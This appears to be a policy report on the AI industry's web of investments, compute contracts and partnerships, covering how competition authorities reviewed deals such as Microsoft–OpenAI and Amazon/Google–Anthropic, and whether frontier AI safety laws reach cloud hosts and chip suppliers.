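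Famous companies get much more coverage than others. Merging reports within each month removes some of the repetition, so 35 documents about the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership in April 2026 became one link. But reports of the same relationship in another month create a new link. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, and their investment, partnership and supply ties add up to at least 134 links, while the average actor has about 17 links with all other actors combined. About 80% of links rest on a single document.

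The choice of sources has a similar effect. The program searched Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and VentureBeat separately, and these three sites supplied about 46% of the records. Many documents are press releases, which tend to present a partnership at its most promising.

The researchers searched in English, which probably hides much of the Chinese supply chain. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China. Huawei was one of the 36 search terms, yet it is not among the five actors with the most semiconductor links. This may be partly because Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

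Because of these gaps, the map works better for finding ties to investigate than for ranking companies. For instance, it can connect deals from separate articles into a loop that few readers of any one article would have noticed. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, MGX bought shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft. But nothing in the records indicates that Microsoft's $1.5 billion reached OpenAI, so this may not be circular financing.

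### Maps of models and chips

An earlier study, *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), mapped products instead of organisations. It recorded 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, and 356 dependencies between these products, such as the reliance of Microsoft's Bing search engine on OpenAI's GPT-4. A link like this shows which product would suffer if the model became unavailable, which a link labelled "partnership" does not. However, the graph was far smaller than the 2026 network, and a company can depend on another for money or chips without using its models.

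Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, offers much more complete records of one part of the industry. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to build family trees for 1.86 million models, linking each adapted model to the one its developer started from. The July 2025 version of the data contains about 3 million such links, according to *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026). The trees leave out the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they give unused models the same weight as popular ones.

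Downloads are one way to correct for that. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads were of models at least two adaptations away from the original. Long chains of dependence therefore account for a modest but real share of use. Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026) studied about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. China would therefore rank first on a map of open models, even though it would look marginal on a map of chip ownership.

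A map of chip owners also doesn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it because they own almost none of the chips they rely on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Estimated use, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
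| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the time, roughly three times what DeepMind used. Much of the rest ran Google's own products or served cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI uses 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute and that all five developers together probably use less than half. A map that starts from model providers could therefore miss many of the ties behind the rest, such as those that support advertising systems.

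Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that controls them, even if outside investors own part of the data centre. This is sensible for studying who can train large models but less useful for tracing losses, because outside investors can own most of a site. Outside funds own 80% of Meta's campus in Louisiana, for example.

Another approach is to study each type of business separately, without tracing the links between individual companies. *The AI Supply Chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, describes the market structure of hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Such a study can show that a market has few sellers, but not which developers would lose their compute if one of them failed.

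### What a better map would need

In *LLM Latent Edge Measurement*, Yang and Zhang (2026) take a step towards measuring how important each link is. They used language models to read the annual reports of 42 large listed companies and score, from 0 to 1, how much each company depends on each partner, with a separate score for each direction. Their network has 149 links, and the strongest is between CoreWeave and Nvidia, which makes all of CoreWeave's GPUs.

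An AI agent with web access tried to refute 30 of these links. It confirmed 23, judged four plausible and refuted three, which were all among the weakest. But the scores are still a language model's judgement of importance, and annual reports are often vague. Of 547 records from the reports, 28.3% gave only a category of partner, such as payment processors. Yang and Zhang also link companies that share a partner, giving little weight to very common partners, above all TSMC. This helps them sort companies into groups, but it could hide the chokepoints that matter most when studying dependence.

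The best model for a map weighted by money and replaceability comes from outside the AI industry. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) used Hungarian value-added tax records to calculate how much each of 91,595 firms bought from each of the others. They then simulated removing one firm at a time to see how the damage would spread to its customers and suppliers.

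The simulation separates essential inputs from non-essential ones. A firm's output cannot exceed what its scarcest essential input allows. A factory with 90% of the electricity it needs but only 40% of the metal can produce at most 40% of its normal output. Losing a non-essential input, such as consulting, reduces output only in proportion to that input's weight.

In the researchers' main scenario, 32 firms could each disrupt about 23% of the country's output, while 99.8% of firms could each affect less than 1%. The 32 included both large and small firms. About two-thirds of them depended so heavily on one another that if one failed, the others would too. The rest supplied that group, directly or indirectly, much as the lens maker supplies the chip factory. When the researchers treated every input as non-essential, the 32 no longer stood out as extremely risky, so payment data alone would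 not have revealed them.

A similar map of AI companies would need at least the following information.

| Information | What it would correct | Possible source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly payments between each pair of firms | Small pilots counting as much as huge contracts | Tax records, invoices |
| Contract dates, minimums and exit terms | Deals that have shrunk or ended | Contracts |
| Whether the buyer can operate without the product | Lenses and consulting looking alike | The buyer's engineers |
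| Time needed to switch, and rivals' spare capacity | Replaceable suppliers looking like chokepoints | Trial moves, suppliers' production plans |
| Stocks and the remaining life of equipment | Slow failures looking like sudden ones | Inventory and equipment records |

The last row matters more for AI than for many industries. A developer could lose compute within days or months if its cloud company stopped renting to it. If ASML stopped delivering machines, existing chips would still work and TSMC could keep using its current machines, so the worst damage might take years to appear.

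Deciding which inputs are essential would take the most care. In their main scenario, Diem and colleagues assumed that service firms have no essential inputs. Cloud companies and model developers would count as service firms, so the simulation could seriously understate the effects of losing chips or compute. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) instead uses an expert survey of 56 industries. Those categories are still too coarse for AI, because TPUs and GPUs come from the same industry and would count as interchangeable.

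The payment data would also be hard to get. The United States has no value-added tax, so researchers cannot reconstruct its supply network the way Diem and colleagues reconstructed Hungary's. Even with access to the records, researchers might not be able to make the results public. Data-protection rules prevented the Hungarian study from naming any of the 32 firms.

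## Do competition authorities misjudge market power?

A company has market power if it can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing so many customers that the change stops paying. Competition authorities try to identify such companies, and to stop mergers that would create more of them. The argument that they misjudge the AI industry rests on four premises:

1. Authorities look mainly at ownership, control and market shares.
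2. AI partnerships pass influence through contracts and minority stakes.
3. Authorities cannot see or count that influence.
4. As a result, they misplace market power.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic are the best test cases, because authorities in several countries examined them and some published their reasoning.

### Control, material influence and passive stakes

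UK merger law has three levels of control over a company's policy, meaning its strategy and market behaviour. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the law, set them out in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). A passive stake falls below all three.

| Position | What the holder can do | Typical source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling interest | Outvote everyone else | More than half of the votes |
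| De facto control | Determine policy without a majority | A large minority of votes when few other shareholders take part |
| Material influence | Affect policy without determining it | A board seat, a veto, or a contract the company depends on |
| Passive stake | Collect a share of the profits | Non-voting shares with no other ties |

The CMA can review a deal that raises one company's level of influence over another, such as from material influence to de facto control. It normally has four months to do so, counted from the deal or from when the important facts become known. The target must also have enough UK turnover, or the two companies must together supply a large enough share of some product in the UK.

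In a 2024 decision on Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, the CMA reasoned that an agreement to supply compute or distribute models could also create material influence if the developer came to depend on it. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA took the same approach to both of Anthropic's partnerships. Ownership and market share tests determine which deals an authority may review, but the CMA looked well beyond them when it judged influence, so the premise that authorities look mainly at these measures is only partly right.

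### Three UK decisions

Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since its first investment in July 2019. The CMA agreed but was too late to review that investment. It had not investigated in 2019 because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft sent it a briefing note about a further $10 billion investment in February 2023, the CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft's influence had not changed.

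The remaining question was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA began investigating this in December 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back with Microsoft's support. It found from internal documents that Microsoft had influenced these events but not driven them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before it became public. It helped Altman by offering jobs to him and OpenAI's staff, but most of the staff had themselves threatened to leave.

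The evidence on compute and licensing was less favourable to Microsoft. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its supply of compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In early 2023, OpenAI also discussed collaborating with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but in September 2024 it described potential levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs, which the published decision redacts.

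OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors and other sources of compute. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. Because Microsoft had not moved from influencing that policy to controlling it, the CMA had no jurisdiction.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI six weeks before the CMA's decision on their partnership, and the CMA gave particular weight to this change. The inquiry could last so long because the legal deadline for a first-stage decision runs only from a formal launch. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), a case page it kept updating, the launch came on 4 March 2025, one day before the decision and 15 months after the CMA first invited comments.

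The CMA decided *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) on the simpler tests of turnover and share of supply. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million then required, and the CMA found no product of which the two companies together supplied 25%. It therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, although Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, had invested $4 billion and had a right to advise its managers on significant business issues.

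In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no board seat, and its contracts to supply compute and distribute Claude were not exclusive. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, but most of it was about engineering. Google had a right to be consulted on significant business issues, but so did other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's.

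This reasoning relied partly on Amazon. Anthropic bought compute from both Amazon and Google, sold Claude through both, and had other investors with as much expertise as Google. These facts are a sound reason to think Google couldn't dictate to Anthropic, but they don't show whether Amazon, the larger supplier at the time, could. The CMA had closed its Amazon case two months earlier without answering that question.

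Both decisions also describe much smaller partnerships than today's. Anthropic's publicly reported spending commitments to Amazon and Google have since grown from a few billion dollars each to more than $100 billion each. Anthropic now also has more suppliers and access to the stock market, so its dependence on either company has not grown in proportion. UK merger law does not require the CMA to look again because a contract has grown. The CMA would need a new deal that raised Amazon's or Google's influence over Anthropic to a higher level.

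### No jurisdiction does not mean no harm

EU merger law sets a higher threshold for review than the UK's. The European Commission can review a deal only if it gives one company lasting control over another, meaning the ability to exercise decisive influence, and material influence is not enough. In June 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI and that the merger question was closed. She added that the Commission was still asking about exclusivity in the partnership under the EU's other competition rules.

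Germany's law covers weaker influence, and its Federal Cartel Office concluded in November 2023 that Microsoft had probably gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019. But OpenAI did too little business in Germany at that time for the deal to fall under German merger control, and the office did not think that the later investments were a new merger. It warned that it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence increased.

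Three authorities did treat a different kind of deal as a merger. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a developer of AI models, and bought a licence to its technology. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The German office again found too little business in Germany to review it. The European Commission lost its chance to review the deal when seven EU countries withdrew their requests for it to take the case. They did so after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

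| Deal | Authority | Could it review the deal? | Did it find harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | UK, 2025 | No: high influence, but no new control | Not decided |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | No: no lasting control | Not decided |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Germany, 2023 | No: too little German business in 2019 | Not decided |
| Amazon–Anthropic | UK, 2024 | No: too little turnover, too small a share | Not decided |
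| Google–Anthropic | UK, 2024 | No: no material influence | Not decided |
| Microsoft–Mistral | UK, 2024 | No: no material influence | Not decided |
| Microsoft–Inflection | UK, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Germany, 2024 | No: too little German business | Not decided |
| Microsoft–Inflection | European Commission, 2024 | No: countries withdrew their requests | Not decided |

Authorities decided whether the deal would harm competition in only one of these nine cases. The CMA found that it lacked the power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and wrote that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". Readers could easily have missed this, because a typical headline was TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*.

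### Why the classification matters

Suppose six companies sell AI models. A and B each have 30% of the market, and the other four have 10% each. Authorities usually calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Here the index is 30² + 30² + 4 × 10², or 2,200. If A and B merged, their combined 60% would contribute 3,600 instead of 1,800, and the index would rise by 1,800 to 4,000.

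Now suppose A instead buys a passive 27% stake in B, the same fraction that Microsoft holds in OpenAI. Market shares don't change, so the ordinary index stays at 2,200. But A now has less reason to compete with B. If A raises its price and the customers who leave spread out in proportion to market share, 30 of every 70 go to B. For each $100 of profit the departing customers bring their new suppliers, B earns about $43, and A gets about $12 of that through its stake.

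Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, adjusted the index to include such incentives. Their method separates a shareholder's financial interest, its claim on profits, from its control over decisions. In the standard model behind the index, companies choose how much to sell, and each company's profit margin is proportional to its market share. If A owns a fraction β of B, A also loses money when it pushes down the price B receives. A's margin is then proportional to

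s_A + βs_B

where s_A and s_B are the two market shares. The index weights each company's margin by its share, so the stake adds βs_As_B. For the 27% stake, that is 0.27 × 30 × 30, or 243.

The increase is far larger if the stake also gives A power over B's decisions.

| A's position in B | Amount added | Rise | New index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive 27% stake | βs_As_B | 243 | 2,443 |
| 27% stake, with influence in proportion to it | [β + β/(β² + (1 − β)²)]s_As_B | 644 | 2,844 |
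| 27% stake, with full control | (β + 1/β)s_As_B | 3,576 | 5,776 |
| Full merger | 2s_As_B | 1,800 | 4,000 |

The second row assumes that one other investor owns the remaining 73% of B. The figure in the third row is higher than for a full merger because A's owners keep every dollar that A earns but only 27 cents of each dollar that B earns. If they controlled B, they would gain if it raised its prices and lost customers to A, an incentive that a merged company would not have.

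Even the passive stake can matter. Under their 2023 guidelines, US authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. A rise of 243 points to 2,443 would exceed both thresholds, but an authority that ignored passive stakes would record no change. A 15% stake would add 135 points, which also exceeds the 100-point threshold.

The same reasoning can also apply to some contracts. If B paid A 20% of its revenue, A would lose 20 cents of every dollar that falling prices cost B, just as if it owned a fifth of B. That would add 180 points, although A would own no shares. A cap on the payments would weaken the effect. If B were certain to reach the cap anyway, taking B's customers would do little more than delay A's payments. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is capped, but the amount of the cap is not public.

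These calculations depend on how much control a stake gives, which *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) lists as an unsettled question. In the table, the same 27% stake adds anywhere from 243 to 3,576 points, depending on the control assumed. The CMA could not have used a formula to work out where Microsoft stood in that range, so it spent months reading emails and strategy papers.

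The example also covers only companies that compete, as Google and Anthropic do with Gemini and Claude. Most of the influence in AI partnerships is between suppliers and customers. The economists Hunold and Schluetter argue that authorities can make mistakes if they treat a supplier's stake in its customer as fundamentally different from a customer's stake in its supplier. If a shareholder can influence a company, the company starts to act as though it owned part of the shareholder. A developer under a cloud company's influence might therefore choose that company's chips even when another chip is better, and the cloud company's market share would then partly reflect that influence.

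### What authorities could see

One episode supports the claim that authorities cannot see the influence in these deals. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed a side letter that gave Google its consultation rights. The CMA learned of them 18 months later, in April 2024, and only because it was looking into Amazon's partnership. Companies do not have to notify the CMA before completing a merger, or a partnership that they think falls outside merger law. A deal can therefore go unnoticed until an authority has another reason to ask about it.

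When competition authorities asked for information, they received a great deal. The CMA obtained contracts, board-level correspondence and internal strategy documents, and the FTC in the United States also obtained the partners' agreements. Both authorities removed most of the commercially sensitive terms before publishing, so critics who know only the published versions may underestimate how much the officials knew.

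The fifth section of the FTC staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers listed areas to watch. Staff wrote that the partnerships might limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for a developer to change clouds, and give cloud companies information that their competitors lacked. Staff did not try to measure market power. They wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, but that someone could do one with traditional antitrust tools.

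The commissioners disagreed about the report's section on the partnerships' possible effects. When the FTC (2025) published the report on 17 January, three days before the change of president, its chair, Lina Khan, warned that such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, were less willing to draw conclusions. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Ferguson joined, Holyoak (2025) welcomed the report's detail on how the partnerships worked but dissented from that section.

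Holyoak wrote that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI, and that policymakers should pay attention to the staff's findings. She also wanted to know whether contracts between such companies might restrict what users can say. She was cautious mainly because the FTC's decisions affect companies' incentives, and she wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI. Ferguson also supported the factual findings and set out his concerns in a separate statement. He became the FTC's chair a few days later.

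Both sides of this dispute reviewed the same contracts but disagreed about whether the terms justified a warning before anyone had shown harm.

### The case that authorities were right to hold back

Without the hyperscalers' money and compute, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become serious competitors to them. Training large models cost more than most investors would risk in 2019 or even in early 2023, and few companies had enough computing power. ChatGPT now has far more users than Microsoft's Copilot, and Claude competes with Gemini on Google's own cloud. OpenAI's contracts have also helped Oracle and CoreWeave grow into alternatives to the largest clouds. If an authority had blocked Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI because it created material influence, it could have prevented much of this competition.

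The influence has also weakened without an order from any authority, as OpenAI gained the right to use other clouds and Anthropic added suppliers. If most of the contracts that looked restrictive in 2023 were gone by 2026, a long legal case would have remedied a problem that no longer existed.

The CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, made a similar case to the CMA about Anthropic. It argued that Amazon and Anthropic overlapped only in developing models, where the CMA itself had identified more than 300 competitors, several of them larger. It also raised concerns about the effect on one class of investors in growing technology companies.

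Finally, an authority that cannot review a deal as a merger can still act on what the companies do afterwards. If Microsoft used its contracts to shut out competitors, laws against restrictive agreements and abuse of a dominant position would apply whether or not it controlled OpenAI. Waiting for such evidence avoids punishing partnerships that turn out well.

Most of this is persuasive about models but less so about compute. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the hyperscalers for users but also pay them enormous sums for capacity, so a new model developer can strengthen the established cloud providers. The five largest owners' share of AI compute rose in 2024 and 2025, even as the number of strong models grew. A count of 300 developers is also a poor measure of market power, because most of them could not replace Claude or ChatGPT for a demanding customer.

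Regulatory scrutiny may have helped loosen the exclusivity terms between Microsoft and OpenAI, since authorities in London, Brussels and Washington were asking about them at the time. But OpenAI also needed more compute than Microsoft was willing to build, which would explain most of the change by itself. Until April 2026, Microsoft largely kept OpenAI's best models away from other clouds, as the authorities had feared.

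### From mergers to conduct

Since 2025, most of the important cases have been about how large companies treat customers and competitors. Of the cases that are public, the UK's are the furthest along. Under a law that took effect in January 2025, the CMA can give a company strategic market status if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then set rules for the company's conduct for five years without first proving that the company broke the law. Apple and Google received this status in October 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*.

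The CMA had good reason to consider cloud companies next. In July 2025, after a market investigation of almost two years, an independent CMA panel found that competition in cloud services was not working well and recommended investigating both Amazon and Microsoft for strategic market status. Instead, in March 2026, the CMA accepted voluntary changes from the two companies and decided to investigate only Microsoft's business software. Slaughter and May's *Cloud remains central to CMA’s approach* explains that this investigation also lets the CMA deal with the main remaining problem in cloud services, Microsoft's use of software licences to affect competition between clouds. The firm lists the government's emphasis on growth among the factors in the decision.

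The voluntary changes did not fully satisfy the CMA. Its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records its October view that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to give customers more choice. On 19 November, the CMA asked developers for evidence about two tools that affect how easily they can switch cloud providers. One manages who may log in to which systems, and the other, Kubernetes, runs software across many machines.

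On 16 October 2026, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the proposal covers operating systems for PCs and servers, office software, security software and databases. The CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when they try to switch, including the way Microsoft's products work together. It also plans to investigate whether other companies' AI tools can compete with Copilot on equal terms. *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (CMA, 2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

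The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", which it identifies partly by counting monthly users. That measure suits social networks but not a cloud service whose customers are businesses with millions of users of their own. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether the largest clouds, Amazon's and Microsoft's, should count as gatekeepers despite not meeting the usual thresholds. It planned to finish in about a year.

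| Authority | Subject | Key steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK CMA | Microsoft's business software, including Copilot | Proposed special status in October 2026, decision due by 13 February 2027 |
| UK CMA | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Voluntary changes in March 2026, new request for evidence in November |
| European Commission | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Investigations opened in November 2025, planned to last about a year |
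| European Commission | Meta's limits on other companies' AI assistants in WhatsApp | Investigation opened in December 2025, preliminary objections in February 2026 |
| US FTC | Microsoft's cloud, licensing and AI businesses | Press reports of an investigation since late 2024, and of demands to competitors in February 2026 |
| Japan Fair Trade Commission | Microsoft's licensing terms on other clouds | Inspection of Microsoft's Japanese offices in February 2026 |
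| China's market regulator | Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox | Preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia broke the terms of approval |

Several of these cases involve licensing because it lets a company use strength in one market to gain customers in another. If a business pays more to run Windows software on Amazon's cloud than on Azure, Azure can win the customer without being the better cloud. European cloud companies complained to the EU about such charges in 2022, as IT Pro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices* reports, and later settled with Microsoft.

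The seven cases are better evidence of where authorities look than of whether they will act effectively. Together with the limits a US court placed on Google's deals for Gemini, they show that authorities now pay close attention to contracts, switching costs and distribution. But none of the seven is mainly about the contracts between a cloud company and a developer it has invested in.

### Information, legal reach or a decision not to act

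Missing information is the weakest explanation. It delayed the CMA's inquiry into Google and Anthropic, and authorities would notice deals sooner if companies had to report large partnerships. But the CMA and the FTC got the documents they asked for. The CMA also judged Microsoft's influence over OpenAI to be high, so it did not overlook Microsoft's power. Published decisions give little support to the argument's final premise, that authorities misjudge where market power lies. The best remaining example is Amazon's influence over Anthropic, which the CMA left undecided.

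Limits on authorities' legal powers explain much more of their inaction than misjudgment does. The CMA could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic was too small in the UK, and the European Commission could not act on influence that fell short of control. Merger law ties a review to the time of a deal, but a developer's dependence can grow for years afterwards as it adapts its software and signs larger contracts. An authority could have reviewed Microsoft's influence over OpenAI when it was new in 2019, but OpenAI had almost no customers to protect then. By 2023, when OpenAI's importance was obvious, the deadline for a review had passed.

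The UK has closed part of this gap. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of supply and £350 million of turnover in the UK, and the other has some UK connection. The two no longer need to sell the same thing, so a cloud company with a third of the market could not rely on a developer's small size to avoid review. The ordinary turnover threshold also rose, from £70 million to £100 million. That is about 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and will be a tiny fraction of its 2026 revenue, so a new deal with Anthropic would probably qualify under either test. The CMA would still have to find that the deal gave the investor more influence than before.

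Some of the limits were self-imposed. The CMA decided not to investigate Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in 2019 and again in early 2023. The first decision was reasonable because OpenAI sold little at the time. The second is more doubtful, because ChatGPT had been out for two months and the new investment was ten times as large as the first. A review might still have failed for lack of a change in control, but it would have taken place while Microsoft was OpenAI's only host.

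Critics see political pressure behind such choices. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove told the BBC, as TechRadar reports, that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the CMA. Six weeks before the OpenAI decision, the government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The timing looks bad, but the decision's legal reasoning is still sound, because Microsoft's admission about 2019 and its loss of exclusivity in 2025 left the CMA with a weak case for a new change of control.

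The CMA's handling of cloud services is stronger evidence of a decision not to act. By July 2025, it had the findings of a market investigation, a recommendation from its panel and a new law it could use without a merger. It chose voluntary changes from Amazon and Microsoft, and 15 months after the recommendation it was asking them to do more. The delay cannot be explained by missing information or a lack of legal power. Voluntary changes can work faster than formal rules, which companies often challenge in court, but the CMA's review suggests these did not go far enough.

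The proposed status for Microsoft would give the CMA power over how Copilot competes with other AI tools in office software. It would not cover the compute Microsoft rents to OpenAI, or Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic. To set rules for those, the CMA would have to open the cloud investigation it put aside in March 2026.

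## Do safety regulators look in the right place?

Safety rules for advanced AI apply mostly to the companies that train the models. Those developers depend on hosts, chip suppliers and distributors, so the rules may not cover some of the companies that could prevent harm.

Critics of the current rules make three separate claims. Cloud hosts and chip suppliers could restrain developers, but the law doesn't require them to. Many products share one model or cloud, so a single fault can reach all of them. And large compute commitments push developers to release models before they are ready.

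### Whom the rules bind

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, since August 2025. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of their training data and give companies that build on them enough information to use them properly. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as systemic risks.

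California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer above that threshold to publish a basic report on each new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. All developers above the threshold have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that similar EU disclosures go to regulators, not the public.

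New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has since passed a law that, unlike the other two, requires outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but the table includes it because it would have applied further up the supply chain.

| Law | Threshold | Duties on cloud hosts and chip suppliers | Firms that build on another company's model |
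| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | About 10²³ operations for a general-purpose model, 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | None for hosting a model or selling chips | Count as developers if their changes use over a third of the original training compute |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million of revenue | None | Outside the law unless they use that much compute themselves |
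| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of revenue for the main duties | None | Outside the law unless they train a frontier model |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of training cost | Hosts had to identify large customers, keep records and be able to shut them down | Covered if their changes used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $10 million |

An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. About 8,000 of them would need a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic could have performed that many in two and a half days with the chips Epoch AI estimates it was using at the end of 2025.

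Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded California's compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. More efficient training could also bring more dangerous models below the threshold.

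SB 53's revenue test can miss developers that spend far more than they earn, which matters more in an industry where suppliers fund their customers. The test adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own, but a company is an affiliate only if control links the two. If a cloud company with a minority stake paid for $5 billion of compute for a start-up with $100 million of sales, the start-up would avoid the heavier duties under the revenue test but not under a test based on spending.

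Three major federal bills are pending in December 2026. The earliest, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July, seven weeks after its discussion draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

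| Bill | Main approach | Who tests the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions | Government evaluators inside the companies |

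In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as a set of requirements for frontier labs, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Like the state laws, all of these measures focus on developers.

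### Could hosts and chip suppliers do more?

The argument for regulating further up the chain is that a few suppliers are easier to supervise than thousands of AI products, and that developers can't easily replace those suppliers. Cen and colleagues suggest that companies that control scarce resources at the top of the chain can indirectly control risks further down. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a regulation's effects depend on the supply of the inputs it affects, especially those that are hardest to replace. Akimitsu draws partly on studies of price controls, which are good evidence about who bears a rule's cost but weaker evidence that a chip maker could make a model safer.

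A cloud host knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can turn them off. Its records could show that a customer had enough compute to pass 10²⁶ operations, but not whether the customer used it for one large training run, several small ones or answering users' questions. A developer could also divide its work among several hosts, none of which would see the total.

Looking more closely would mean examining customers' data and code, which cloud companies promise to keep private. Microsoft ran into this limit in 2025, after *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's content. Using its own business records and the newspaper's reporting, it found evidence supporting parts of the story, and it cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services that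 September. Microsoft could act once it knew where to look, but it had learned of the problem from journalists.

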